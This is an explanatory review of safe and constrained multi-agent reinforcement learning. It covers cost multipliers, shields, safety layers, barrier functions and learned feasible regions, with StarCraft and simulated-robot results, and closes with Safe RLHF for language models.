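One multiplier serves the whole team. After each real episode with team cost C, the program applies this rule four times, where d is the limit:

$$\beta\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\beta+0.00001\,(C-d)\big)$$

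The cost C is measured in the real episode because the world model tends to underestimate it. In 17 of the 18 runs that Shmueli and Shperberg checked, the real cost over 14 steps was higher than the imagined cost. In the runs with the learned price, the model missed about a third of the real cost. A multiplier that follows imagined cost would therefore stop rising too early. When they tested this on HalfCheetah with a limit of 25, the final cost averaged 87, compared with 16.6 when the multiplier followed measured cost, though the three runs differed widely.

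They also prove that the gap between real and imagined cost equals the sum of two kinds of error, one in the predicted cost of each step and one in the predicted next state. A designer could in principle turn bounds on these errors into a safety margin. With their settings, the margin becomes useless once the average error in the next-state probabilities exceeds 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. They had no usable margin because the upper bounds they could establish from their data on each agent's error ranged from about 0.45 to 0.77 across runs.

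Measured cost does not help if the world model misses a danger entirely. In the paper's example, the limit is zero and an unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a real cost of 1, but the model predicts a cost of 0. The multiplier rises forever, but the penalty is the multiplier times the predicted cost, so it stays at zero and the agent keeps choosing the unsafe action.

### Results at equal numbers of interactions

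Shmueli and Shperberg tested the method on battles from StarCraft, a strategy computer game, in which each unit on one side is an agent with a limited view. Each unit the team loses adds 1 to its cost. If an episode ends with enemies still alive, each of the team's surviving units normally adds 1 as well. A team of eight that hides until time runs out therefore has the same cost, 8, as a team that dies fighting. The researchers designed this cost themselves, and it measures failure as well as danger.

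The experiments used 12 battles, each run with a limit of zero and with one other limit, making 24 configurations. After 100,000 interactions, CA-MAMBA had a lower cost than both MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian in 23 configurations and a higher share of wins in 22. The table shows four configurations, with the average cost first and the share of battles won second.

| Battle and limit | CA-MAMBA, 100,000 | MAPPO-Lagrangian, 100,000 | MAPPO-Lagrangian, 1 million | MAPPO-Lagrangian, 5 million |
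|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Marines against 8, limit 0 | 2.05, 95% | 8.00, 0% | 5.67, 61% | 0.90, 100% |
| 8 Marines against 8, limit 4 | 5.03, 69% | 8.00, 0% | 5.96, 53% | 1.10, 99% |
| 3 Marines against 3, limit 1 | 0.60, 96% | 3.00, 0% | 0.05, 100% | 0.02, 100% |
| 3 Stalkers against 4 Zealots, limit 1 | 2.47, 31% | 3.00, 0% | 3.02, 0% | 3.00, 0% |

The comparison at 100,000 interactions mainly measures how fast each method learns to fight. Each baseline had won no battles on 22 of the 24 configurations, and a team that never wins has close to the maximum cost. With ten times the data, MAPPO-Lagrangian was roughly level with CA-MAMBA, and with 50 times the data it was ahead on both measures in 18 configurations. On the median configuration, it needed more than ten and at most 20 times as many interactions to catch up. CA-MAMBA's advantage is that it needs far fewer interactions, but MAPPO-Lagrangian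 would often do better if simulation time were unlimited.

After 100,000 interactions, no method met a limit of zero casualties, but CA-MAMBA met five of the 12 limits above zero. MAPPO-Lagrangian needed 1 million interactions to meet five of those 12 and met eight after 5 million, while MACPO met five after 5 million. MAPPO-Lagrangian also later met one limit of zero, in the battle of two Marines against one Zealot.

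Teams missed some limits that they were capable of meeting. In the battle of eight Marines, CA-MAMBA missed a limit of 4 with a cost of 5.03, but with a limit of 0 it reached 2.05, well under 4. The rule for updating the multiplier probably explains this. While the team loses all eight units, a limit of 0 raises the multiplier by eight steps per update, and a limit of 4 raises it by only four. The looser limit therefore kept the multiplier low for longer. The same happened in two other battles, although in a fourth the looser limit led to a much lower cost.

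### Cost during training

Shmueli and Shperberg do not report total violations for StarCraft, but the total can be calculated from the multiplier when the limit is zero. The multiplier then never falls, and each unit of cost raises it by 0.00004. In the battle of eight Marines it ended at 0.54, so the team's total cost was about 13,500 over 100,000 interactions. MAPPO-Lagrangian still had an average cost of 5.67 after ten times as many interactions, so it almost certainly accumulated a higher total before it reached the same level.

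The results differ on the simulated robots. These tasks again use Ant and HalfCheetah, but each step above a speed limit has a cost of 1, and the usual cost limit is 25 per episode. On Ant with two agents, CA-MAMBA's average cost rose to 53 after 700,000 interactions and 83 after 800,000, then fell to 17 by the end, at 1 million. The method ended within its cost limit but had exceeded it earlier, which the final figure alone does not show.

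The total cost in that run was about 23,000. One million steps contain at least 1,000 episodes, so the limit allowed a total of at least 25,000, which makes the signed cumulative violation negative. Counting only the excess gives a total of about 14,500. Shmueli and Shperberg acknowledge that MACPO had almost no excess over the same number of steps. They conclude that the world model reduces the total cost of reaching a good policy but does not make each interaction safer.

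### How the price changes behaviour

To separate the effect of the price from that of the world model, Shmueli and Shperberg trained the team of eight Marines under six pricing rules, three times each, with a limit of zero:

| Pricing rule | Final price | Average cost | Battles won |
|---|---|---|---|
| No price | 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| Multiplier from imagined cost | 0.22 | 2.49 | 95% |
| Multiplier from measured cost | 0.54 | 2.05 | 95% |
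| Fixed at parity | 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at five times parity | 5 | 8.00 | 0% |
| PID rule on measured cost | 8.28 | 8.00 | 0% |

Up to parity, a higher penalty improved both safety and performance. This makes sense in a battle, because a unit that stays alive can keep shooting. The differences between the three middle rules are small given only three runs each, but all three did far better than no penalty.

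At five times parity, the agents learned to avoid combat. Nearly every episode ran out of time, so they won nothing and incurred the maximum cost. Shmueli and Shperberg say the penalty was too high before the model had learned the task. Discounting may have contributed. The cost of a unit lost in battle counts at once, but the cost for survivors is added only at the end of the episode, when discounting has shrunk it. Minimising discounted cost can therefore favour hiding, even though the limit applies to the undiscounted total.

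The PID rule, which stabilised training for single robots, made things worse here. Its proportional term equals the current excess, so the multiplier rose to 8 as soon as a team lost all eight units. The agents then hid, which kept the cost at 8 and the multiplier above 8. The rule relies on a higher multiplier leading to a lower cost, but in this battle it led to a higher one. A designer who watched only the multiplier might conclude that the limit was impossible to meet.

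The learned multiplier has the opposite problem of moving too slowly. At the team's final cost of about 2, it would need roughly 5,600 more episodes to rise from 0.54 to parity.

The HalfCheetah experiment shows learned restraint more clearly. The robot exceeded the speed limit in 40% to 47% of steps without a penalty, and in less than 0.3% with the penalty fixed at parity. The cost here counts fast steps directly, so the experiment measured slower motion. The reward fell only moderately, from about 2,600 to between 1,900 and 2,300, but the size of this loss is uncertain because the runs without a penalty varied so much.

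With a strict limit of 5, the learned multiplier ended with an average cost of 18.2, while all six runs with the multiplier fixed at 1 ended within the limit and earned about the same reward. A fixed multiplier does not adjust to the limit, so at a limit of 25 the same value made the robot slower than necessary. Starting the multiplier at 1 and then letting it adapt gave an average cost of 4.0 and a higher average reward than keeping it fixed, but one of the three runs still exceeded the limit of 5. Raising the multiplier's step size tenfold also met the limit, but with 25% less reward.

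These tests suggest that the world model's cost estimates were good enough to support stricter limits than the learned multiplier achieved. The tests cover one task per benchmark, and on Ant none of the three multiplier rules met the strictest limits.

### Low cost without restraint

A low cost can also come from a policy that has barely learned anything. In the speed tasks at 1 million interactions, the baselines had almost no cost and very little reward. All values below are for a limit of 25.

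| Task | MACPO: reward, cost | MAPPO-Lagrangian: reward, cost | CA-MAMBA: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, two agents | 268, 0.2 | 439, 0.1 | 1,836, 17.4 |
| Ant, four agents | 374, 0.3 | 562, 0.3 | 1,574, 0.5 |
| HalfCheetah, two agents | 207, 0.0 | 791, 0.2 | 2,527, 16.6 |

Shmueli and Shperberg explain that the baselines had not yet learned to move fast enough to break the speed limit. Results from longer training support this explanation for MACPO, whose rewards had risen to between 798 and 1,374 after 10 million interactions, and its costs to between 10.5 and 23.6. After the same amount of training, however, MAPPO-Lagrangian reached a reward of 1,866 on Ant with four agents at a cost of 0.1, so it had learned to run while staying below the speed limit.

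A second StarCraft experiment shows the same problem with a different cost, which counts pairs of moving allied units that come too close together. MACPO after 1 million interactions had a lower collision cost than CA-MAMBA after 100,000 in five of ten battles, but it never won in seven of the ten. In the battle of three Stalkers against four Zealots, for example, a comparison of costs alone would rank MACPO as safer, with a cost of zero against 0.26 for CA-MAMBA, but MACPO never won that battle and CA-MAMBA won 6% of the time.

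Agents may incur little cost because they are restrained or because they cannot yet do the task. Two checks help to distinguish these cases. One is to look at the reward at the same point in training. The other is to train agents without a penalty on cost, which shows how much cost they would incur once they can do the task. The agents that hid from the enemy are a third case, since they had learned a definite but useless behaviour.

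### Deciding who gives way

The messages in CA-MAMBA contain each agent's last action and internal state but not its next action, so two robots at a crossing couldn't use them to agree on who goes first. When Shmueli and Shperberg made agents act without messages, average reward fell from 2,527 to 982 in HalfCheetah but did not fall in Ant with four agents. The effect on cost was inconsistent.

In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026) let agents agree on a joint action before they act. For every pair of agents, a shared neural network predicts a task value and a constraint value for each combination of the two agents' actions. The method adds up the task values across pairs and subtracts the sum of the constraint values multiplied by a weight λ. If one joint action has a total task value of 10 and a total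 constraint value of 5, and another has totals of 9 and 1, the agents choose the second whenever λ is above 0.25.

An agent belongs to several pairs, whose preferred actions may conflict, so the agents exchange several rounds of messages. For each of its actions, an agent learns the best total value that its partners could achieve with it, taking their other pairings into account, and then picks the action with the highest total. With ten agents this involves 45 pairs, whereas a direct search would have to compare almost 10 million joint actions if each agent had five possible moves. Message passing gives only an approximate result when pairs overlap, as they do in any team of three or more.

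The experiments used a simple task in which 3 to 10 agents on a flat square had to cover an equal number of landmarks without colliding. After training the team once, the designer can try different penalty weights without retraining. With three agents and moderate weights between 0.05 and 1, the team covered 70% to 82% of landmarks and scored 93% to 99% on the paper's safety measure. For a given level of safety, the method's best results covered at least as many landmarks as the baselines, including MAPPO-Lagrangian. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it was shown at many settings and each baseline at only one or a few. The larger teams also had smaller agents, which makes each collision easier to avoid.

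Measured scores were lower when the price was almost zero and when it was 5 or more. The researchers attribute the low scores at almost zero to several agents heading for the same landmark, which caused collisions and left other landmarks uncovered. They attribute those at 5 or more to erratic evasive moves, which could cause new collisions. Together with the hiding Marines, the results at high prices suggest that a very high price can increase the cost it is supposed to reduce.

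The theoretical claims are weaker than the experiments. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues state that the multiplier converges to its optimal value and that the resulting policy solves the constrained problem. They infer this from the one-agent result that the duality gap is zero, but their agents follow a product policy, for which the gap can be positive. Their proof also assumes Slater's condition, which cannot hold when the limit is zero collisions, as it is in the experiments. Their main error bound applies to the accuracy of predicted values and does not limit collisions.

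The researchers also acknowledge that the network predicts future costs as if the agents would ignore the constraint from the next step onwards, although the agents will keep avoiding collisions. They consider this conservative because it overstates future cost, but it can also make agents less careful. Suppose an agent that ignored the constraint would drive into a teammate and stay there. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of 1 per step, touching the teammate now has a predicted cost of 100, and touching it one step later has a predicted cost of 99. Stepping aside therefore seems to save only 1, although an agent that kept stepping aside would save all 100. The researchers accept that their convergence guarantees do not strictly apply to the policy the agents follow. They propose giving the price to the network as an input but have not yet tested this.

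The results also don't show which agent gives way. They count covered landmarks and overlapping pairs for the whole team, so a team in which one agent always steps aside gets the same score as one whose members take turns. Similarly, the StarCraft cost counts every lost unit against every agent, and the results don't show whether the same units die each time. In theory, a shared limit can leave one agent with most of the burden, but these experiments neither confirm nor refute this. Researchers could test it by recording how often each agent waits, turns aside or dies.

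## Experiments with limits enforced at every step

A multiplier rises only after the agents have exceeded a limit, so it is poorly suited to a limit they must never exceed. Most methods for hard limits instead use an action filter, which checks each action before the agents carry it out and replaces it if it is unsafe. The filter has to look further ahead than the next step.

### Safe now but unable to stop

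Suppose the two delivery robots drive towards each other in a corridor too narrow for passing, each at 2 metres per second, and each can brake at 1 metre per second squared. A robot moving at speed v and braking at rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. That is 2 metres for each robot, so they need a gap of at least 4 metres between them. At a gap of 3 metres they have not touched and have broken no limit, but even if both brake as hard as they can, each will still be moving at 1 metre per second when they collide. A filter that only ruled out collisions in the next tenth of a second would have approved every action that led to the 3-metre gap.

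The feasible region is the set of states from which the agents can stay safe forever, which control theorists call a controlled invariant set. A state is feasible if some joint policy keeps h(x), a safety margin that is negative only in forbidden states, at or above zero at every later step. In the corridor, a gap of 3 metres is outside the region at 2 metres per second but inside it at 1 metre per second, because the robots then need only 1 metre to stop.

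Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, argue that most team methods overlook this region. No policy can meet the limit from outside it, so it makes no sense to ask for the highest reward within the limit there. The main approaches differ in how they find the region and in what the designer must supply:

| Method | Needed in advance | Where the check runs |
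|---|---|---|
| Shield | A coarse model of how joint actions change the state | One central program, or one per part of the environment |
| Safety layer | Recorded transitions with measured margins | One central program |
| Barrier function | A model of the agents' motion and a suitable margin function | Can run in each agent |
| Learned safety critic | A way to measure the margin during training | No separate check, since the policies learn it |

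### Shields computed from a model

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extended shielding from one agent to several. The designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "two agents never occupy the same cell", and supplies a coarse model of the environment. A program computes the shield from these before training starts. For collisions, the model may only need to describe how joint actions change the distance between agents. The agents still have to learn everything else about the task.

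The program then treats safety as a game. On each turn, the environment produces an observation and the agents respond with a joint action. They lose if they ever reach a forbidden state. The feasible region of the coarse model is the set of states from which they can always avoid losing. During training, the shield allows any joint action that stays inside this region and replaces any that would leave it.

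The shield changes as few agents' actions as possible. In an example with two agents on a row of cells, if one stays put and its neighbour tries to move into it, the shield makes the neighbour stay as well and gives it a penalty of −1. If two adjacent agents move towards each other, stopping only one isn't enough, because the other would still run into it. The smallest change is then to send one agent backwards while the other advances. The rule doesn't specify which agent retreats, and a model that tracks only distance doesn't record whether there is a wall behind that agent.

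The computation needed for a central shield grows exponentially with the number of agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues therefore also built factored shields, each of which covers one part of the state space and supervises only the agents currently in it. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) reports that later work extended these to dynamic shields. The paper also develops a way to train agents one after another when the dependencies between them do not form a loop. An example of a loop is two robots that block each other's way, unless one of them always has priority.

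ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested both kinds of shield on six problems in grid worlds and a navigation task. One of their learning algorithms could handle only two agents, the other more than four. They report that both shields kept the agents safe throughout learning without making the learned policies worse, whereas penalties in the reward did not reliably prevent collisions. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the coarse model. If a robot sometimes slides one cell further than the model allows, the shield will approve actions that lead to a collision.

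### Safety layers that correct the joint action

A designer without a model can learn one from data. Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, first let the agents act at random and trained a small neural network to predict how each action changes each constraint value at the next step. Their safety layer then takes the actions that all agents propose and finds the closest joint action that satisfies

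$$c_j(x)+g_j(x)^{\top}a\;\le\;C_j\quad\text{for every constraint } j$$

where c_j(x) is the current constraint value, C_j its threshold, a the joint action and g_j(x) the network's estimate of the action's effect. One central program has to see every proposed action to solve this problem.

The layer looks only one step ahead, so the agents can reach a state where no joint action satisfies the condition. The strict version then finds no solution and lets the proposed actions through uncorrected. The softened version lets each constraint value exceed its threshold by an amount ε_j and adds a penalty of 1,000 times the sum of these amounts to the distance it minimises. If the penalty is large enough, the softened version gives the same answer as the strict one whenever a safe action exists. When none exists, it picks an action that keeps the predicted excess small.

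Three simulated agents had to reach their targets without colliding, in 8,000 training episodes with ten random seeds. Under normal conditions, both versions had no collisions during training or testing. The researchers then made the task harder in two ways, by starting the agents in unsafe positions or by disturbing them at random after each step:

| Condition | Safety layer | Collisions in training | Collisions in 100 test episodes | Reward in training |
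|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe starts | None | 174,267 | 1,387 | −94 |
| Unsafe starts | Strict | 27,210 | 137 | −84 |
| Unsafe starts | Softened | 3,977 | 53 | −136 |
| Disturbances | None | 194,844 | 1,500 | −92 |
| Disturbances | Strict | 112,190 | 678 | −90 |
| Disturbances | Softened | 3,899 | 41 | −87 |

The softened layer removed about 98% of collisions, both under disturbances and with unsafe starts. The strict layer did much worse under disturbances, where Sheebaelhamd and colleagues link 57% of episodes to states with no solution, compared with 21% for unsafe starts. They conclude that the softened layer doesn't stop agents from reaching their targets. The results under disturbances fit that conclusion, but with unsafe starts, agents using the softened layer received a clearly lower reward than agents with no layer, even though the reward also penalises collisions.

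The counts probably understate the harm done during learning. They cover the 8,000 training episodes but not the agents' earlier random actions, which produced data for the network. The training program also adds exploration noise after the layer's correction, so the agents' actions can differ from the corrected ones.

### Barrier functions and braking margins

A control barrier function builds foresight into the margin. The filter allows an action u only if the margin does not shrink too fast:

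$$\dot h(x,u)\;\ge\;-\kappa\,h(x)$$

Here ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes and κ is a positive constant. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, and at zero it must not shrink. The condition protects the agents only if there is always an available action that satisfies it, so the designer needs a model of how the agents move and a margin that includes the braking distance.

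In the corridor, let h be the gap minus the 4 metres that the robots need to stop. If they keep their speed, h falls by 4 metres per second, and if they brake fully, it stays constant. With κ = 0.5, the filter lets them keep their speed until the gap is 12 metres, and at 6 metres it requires at least 75% of full braking. With κ = 2, they can keep their speed until the gap is 6 metres. Both settings are safe in theory, but the first makes the robots start slowing down at three times the necessary distance, and the second leaves less room for errors.

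Filters of this type usually solve a small optimisation problem at every step to find the closest permitted action. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, replace this with a direct formula, which made training 14 times as fast. They add a variable μ for the remaining margin and let the controller change it at the rate

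$$\dot\mu=\alpha(\mu)\,u_\mu$$

where α(μ) is zero when μ is zero and rises with it. If the control u_μ is bounded, the margin again has to shrink more slowly as it approaches zero, much as with a barrier function. The formula cancels the effect of the neighbours' motion on the constraint, corrects small deviations and keeps the part of the intended action that doesn't disturb the constraint.

Each agent runs this filter for itself and considers only its three nearest neighbours or obstacles. The distance it must keep is a safety radius plus

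$$\delta=d_0+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where d₀ is a fixed reserve, v is the closing speed and a is the available deceleration. For two agents, a is twice the braking power of one. In the corridor, the closing speed is 4 and a is 2, so without the reserve δ is the same 4 metres as before.

A learned planner gives each agent a new intermediate goal every eight steps, and the filter corrects the agent's movement towards that goal. The researchers trained three agents at a time in six simulated environments. An agent counts as safe if it stays safe for the whole episode, and as successful if it also reaches its goal. Each cell below gives the share of safe agents, then the share of successful ones.

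| Environment | No filter, no planner | Filter only | Filter and planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over any free goals | 32%, 32% | 97.6%, 49% | 99.8%, 87% |
| Own target for each agent | 62%, 60% | 98.8%, 71% | 99.7%, 72% |
| Form a line | 33%, 33% | 96.9%, 48% | 99.7%, 86% |
| Own target, bicycle steering | 61%, 59% | 97.2%, 55% | 98.6%, 65% |
| Drones, simple dynamics | 74%, 40% | 99.6%, 43% | 99.8%, 94% |
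| Drones, realistic dynamics | 74%, 74% | 98.6%, 95% | 99.9%, 99% |

The agents were almost completely safe from the start of training, unlike agents trained with methods that had to learn safety. Those methods included MAPPO-Lagrangian, the multiplier method from the experiments with average limits. Safety stayed close to 100% when the researchers put up to 21 agents or obstacles on a map of the same size.

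### Where the last 2% comes from

Guo and colleagues report violations for less than 2% of agents per episode. That is a very good result for a learning system, but the violations add up over many episodes. In the environment with bicycle steering, 1.4% of agents are unsafe, or about 43 agents in 1,000 episodes with three agents each.

They name four causes, all of which lie outside the assumptions of their proof:

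- The proof is for continuous time, but the program acts in steps. If the corridor robots have a gap of 4.1 metres and keep their speed for another tenth of a second, the gap is 3.7 metres and they can no longer stop in time.
- Each agent ignores everything beyond its three nearest neighbours. When a new neighbour enters this group, the agent may already be too close to it.
- An agent that moves in a plane has two controls, so it can satisfy at most two active constraints exactly. If three others hem it in, the formula returns a compromise.
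- Agents estimate their neighbours' states from their own sensors, and these estimates contain errors.

The braking formula may be another cause. When one robot drives towards a stationary one at a closing speed of 2 metres per second, the formula gives a braking margin of 1 metre, but the moving robot needs 2 metres to stop. The margin is enough only if the stationary robot backs away, which it can't do with a wall behind it. The fixed reserve may cover part of the difference.

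The proof also has a gap. The required distance depends on the closing speed, so its rate of change depends on how hard the neighbour is braking at that moment. The proof assumes only that each agent can observe its neighbours' positions and velocities, which isn't enough to calculate that rate. In practice both agents usually brake, so the error may be small, but the theorem needs a stronger assumption than the paper lists.

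The table also shows that safety depends on the planner as well as the filter. Without the planner, up to 3.1% of agents are unsafe. In the first environment, the planner cuts the share from 2.4% to 0.17%, probably because it keeps agents out of crowded situations where the filter's assumptions fail.

### Learning the feasible region

When the designer has no model of the motion, the agents can try to learn the feasible region itself. Li and Azizan use a safety value function for this:

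$$V_h(x)=\gamma_h\min\{h(x),\,V_h(x')\}$$

Here x′ is the next state if all agents act as safely as they have learned to, and γ_h is a discount factor slightly below one. The value is negative if a forbidden state lies anywhere ahead. In the corridor, it is negative at a gap of 3 metres even though the current margin is positive.

Each agent has two policies. Its safety policy is trained to maximise this value, regardless of reward. Its task policy is trained to gain reward within the team's current estimate of the feasible region, using only actions that keep the system there. Outside that region, it copies the safety policy. The agents update one at a time, which avoids a search over all joint actions.

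For small problems with exact values, Li and Azizan prove that the task policies converge to a generalised Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better alone without breaking the limit. The safe region the algorithm finds can still be too small. Suppose two robots are pushing a bed towards a staircase and can stop it only if both brake. If just one brakes, the bed swings into the wall before it would have reached the stairs. If neither robot's safety policy brakes at first, neither policy improves by braking alone, so the algorithm treats the state as one that cannot be made safe. Li and Azizan accept this limitation because the full search would take too much computation.

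The version for large problems, MADAC, replaces exact values with neural networks and enforces the safety condition with a multiplier for each agent. Li and Azizan acknowledge that it does not inherit the strict guarantees. Their formula discounts distant margins towards zero, so a state that is safe forever has a value of exactly zero, and a network that outputs −0.01 would misclassify it. Li and Azizan mention that the method also works with versions of the formula that add a term for the current margin.

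Experiments on three simulated robots compared MADAC with MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, the standard team methods for average limits. The experiments divided control of each robot among agents in two ways and used five random seeds. The limits covered posture and speed or, for the four-legged Ant, posture and distance from walls. MADAC earned much more reward than both other methods, with as few violations or fewer. MAPPO-Lagrangian matched MADAC's safety only with HalfCheetah, the simplest robot, and MACPO did not reach zero violations even there. Early in HalfCheetah training, however, MACPO had the fewest violations, because MADAC and MAPPO-Lagrangian quickly learned to run too fast and only later learned to slow down. MADAC therefore enforces the limit at every step only after it has learned to do so.

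MADAC's lead in reward over the two safe methods may come partly from its underlying algorithm and not only from the feasible region. MADAC builds on HASAC, which reuses stored experience, whereas MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian discard theirs. On Ant, MADAC got about as much reward as unconstrained HASAC and far more than HAPPO, an unconstrained method that also discards its data. A version of MAPPO-Lagrangian that reused its data would have been a fairer comparison.

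Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, deal with a different obstacle. Under a hard limit, the value of a state jumps at the edge of the feasible region, and neural networks are bad at learning jumps. The researchers also let agents decide at irregular intervals, which makes accurate values harder to learn. Their agents minimise a task loss, such as the distance to a target, and the method adds an allowance z for this loss:

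$$V(x,z)=\min_{u}\max\Big\{\text{worst future constraint value},\;\text{total task loss}-z\Big\}$$

A constraint value above zero means a violation. Suppose a safe route has a worst constraint value of −0.5 and a total loss of 12, while a shortcut through an obstacle has a worst constraint value of 0.3 and a total loss of 8. For the shortcut, the maximum of the worst constraint value and the loss minus the allowance z is at least 0.3, however large z is. For the safe route, this maximum is zero or less once z reaches 12. The smallest z that brings V down to zero is therefore 12, the loss of the best safe route. V also changes smoothly.

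Earlier methods of this type drew z at random during training and had to search for the right value at every step of deployment. Wang and colleagues calculate z during training, using one network that predicts the worst constraint value and another that predicts the loss. After training, each agent's policy needs only that agent's observations. On a small problem with a known solution, the method's values followed the true ones closely. A penalty method, which adds violations to the loss, gave values so far off that the researchers had to divide them by 20 to show them on the same graph.

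In navigation tasks and on simulated walking robots, the method had the lowest or nearly the lowest loss and violation rate in every scenario, but it does not enforce the limit strictly. Setting z below the calculated value raised violations sharply and improved performance only slightly, and setting it higher had the opposite effect. An error in the learned networks would shift the balance between safety and performance in the same way.

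Wang and colleagues describe MACPO as too conservative, but Li and Azizan found that it had the most trouble avoiding violations. The two studies used different tasks, and Wang and colleagues adapted MACPO to continuous time by adding a term to its training, so neither result is strong evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

### How filters affect the agents

A filter can cause deadlock when two robots meet head-on in the corridor. Each robot's policy chooses to go forward, and the filter replaces that with the closest safe action, which is standing still. Both robots stay there without breaking the hard limit. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, the filter alone kept 97.6% of agents safe in the first environment, but only 49% also reached a goal. With bicycle steering, agents with the filter reached their targets slightly less often than agents without it.

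Guo and colleagues answer that a filter needs a learned planner to coordinate the agents. Adding a planner worked very well where agents could share out the goals and for the drones with simple dynamics. It helped less where agents moved in two dimensions and each had its own target, raising the success rate by one percentage point with simple movement and ten with bicycle steering. This may be because agents with their own targets can't swap goals when they block each other. Agents with a planner therefore still need a rule about who gives way.

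Filters can also make agents too cautious. Wang and colleagues found this with a learned barrier function, and attribute it to errors in the function's slope that distort the region it treats as safe. A formula based on distance forbids contact even where the task requires it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less suitable for handling or carrying objects.

An agent that trains with a filter may never learn to be safe without it, because the filter corrects the agent's dangerous actions and the agent doesn't experience their consequences. In the experiment with unsafe starts, agents with the softened layer had about 0.50 collisions per episode during training and 0.53 afterwards, so 8,000 episodes of training brought no visible improvement. Some of these collisions were probably unavoidable given the starting positions.

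ElSayed-Aly and colleagues address this by penalising every agent whose action the shield changes. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues suggest rewarding agents for needing fewer corrections, which might make the central layer unnecessary after training, but they leave this for later work. Both ideas bring back the problem of choosing a penalty weight. This choice matters less while the filter stays in place, because a bad weight then reduces performance but not safety.

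Guo and colleagues instead keep the filter permanently and train only the planner. They add that a fixed filter makes learning more stable, because the planner always faces the same low-level behaviour. This is true for the team as a whole, but each agent's surroundings still change as its teammates learn. Because the filter is permanent, its sensors and motion model must also stay accurate for as long as the robots operate.

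## Evidence from physical machines and language models

MACPO, MADAC and CA-MAMBA all learned in simulators, where collisions cause no physical damage. A physical robot can learn a constrained policy in the building where it will work, but then every violation during training is a real accident. Alternatively, engineers can train the policy in a simulator and copy it to the robot, so a trial on the real machine tests only the final policy.

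### From simulator to machine

The first route is hard because the benchmarks use so much training. At ten steps per second, a physical robot would need about 12 days nonstop to complete the 10 million steps of the simpler Safety Gym runs. Even if it stayed exactly at the usual limit, 250,000 of those steps would be unsafe.

Copying a policy trained in simulation avoids those accidents, but the limit then holds only if the simulator is accurate. Suppose two delivery robots learned in simulation that they can brake at 1 metre per second squared, but on a polished floor they manage only 0.8. From 2 metres per second, each needs 2.5 metres to stop instead of 2, so if they are driving towards each other and the policy starts braking at a gap of 4 metres, they collide. The multiplier can't correct this, because it normally stops changing when training ends.

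The number of trials matters too. If a robot completes 20 runs without a violation, the true share of unsafe runs could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a violation. Tests of a team also have to include situations that can cause joint violations, such as two robots reaching a crossing at the same moment.

The survey *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2023) found relatively few studies that explicitly examine safety in multi-agent reinforcement learning. The more popular approaches end the episode when an agent breaks a rule or subtract points from the reward, and neither guarantees safety. The survey predates MADAC and CA-MAMBA, but the results for those two methods also come from simulators, so they provide little evidence about physical teams.

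### Separate models for help and harm

Language models allow a more direct test because the model being trained is the one people will use. Violations during training also do less damage than they would with a robot, since a harmful response reaches only other programs and paid annotators. This is not true if the model can run commands or send messages during training.

A common way to fine-tune a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which of the two they prefer. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. In the terms used for robots, the language model is the policy, each piece of text it adds is an action, and a complete response is an episode.

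Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, treated reinforcement learning from human feedback as a constrained problem. When a prompt asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a full answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer, so a single overall preference has to mix two judgements. They therefore asked crowdworkers to rank responses separately for helpfulness and for harm, and to mark a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The workers agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

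The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. A separate cost model learns from the harm rankings and also from the safety labels, which give the number zero a meaning. If the cost model assigns a response the cost C, the predicted probability that people would call it harmful is

$$P(\text{harmful})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-C}}$$

A cost of 0 therefore corresponds to 50%, a cost of 2 to 88% and a cost of −2 to 12%.

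Dai and colleagues first wrote down a limit of zero for every response to every prompt. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, they replaced it with a limit on the average:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]\le d$$

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's response, R is the predicted helpfulness and d is the limit. A multiplier then rises and falls with the excess cost, as in the primal-dual loop for robots. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also work with images, gives the update rule as

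$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

where α is a step size and J_C is the excess cost, estimated with a moving average. The logarithm keeps the multiplier above zero. It also makes a low multiplier slow to recover. For the same small excess, a multiplier of 0.1 rises by only about a hundredth as much as a multiplier of 1. If a model has stayed below the limit for a long time, the penalty may therefore react late when its costs start to climb.

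### Fewer harmful answers, for several reasons

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and ran the whole procedure three times. Each round used new responses, new human labels and new reward and cost models. From the second round on, the researchers also tried to provoke harmful answers (red-teaming) and added the prompts that succeeded. On separate evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human judges also found the final model more helpful, by 364 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. That lead corresponds to winning about 89% of direct comparisons.

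This is a large improvement, as measured by people rather than by the cost model. The limit alone didn't produce it, because the model also trained on three rounds of new data aimed at its weaknesses.

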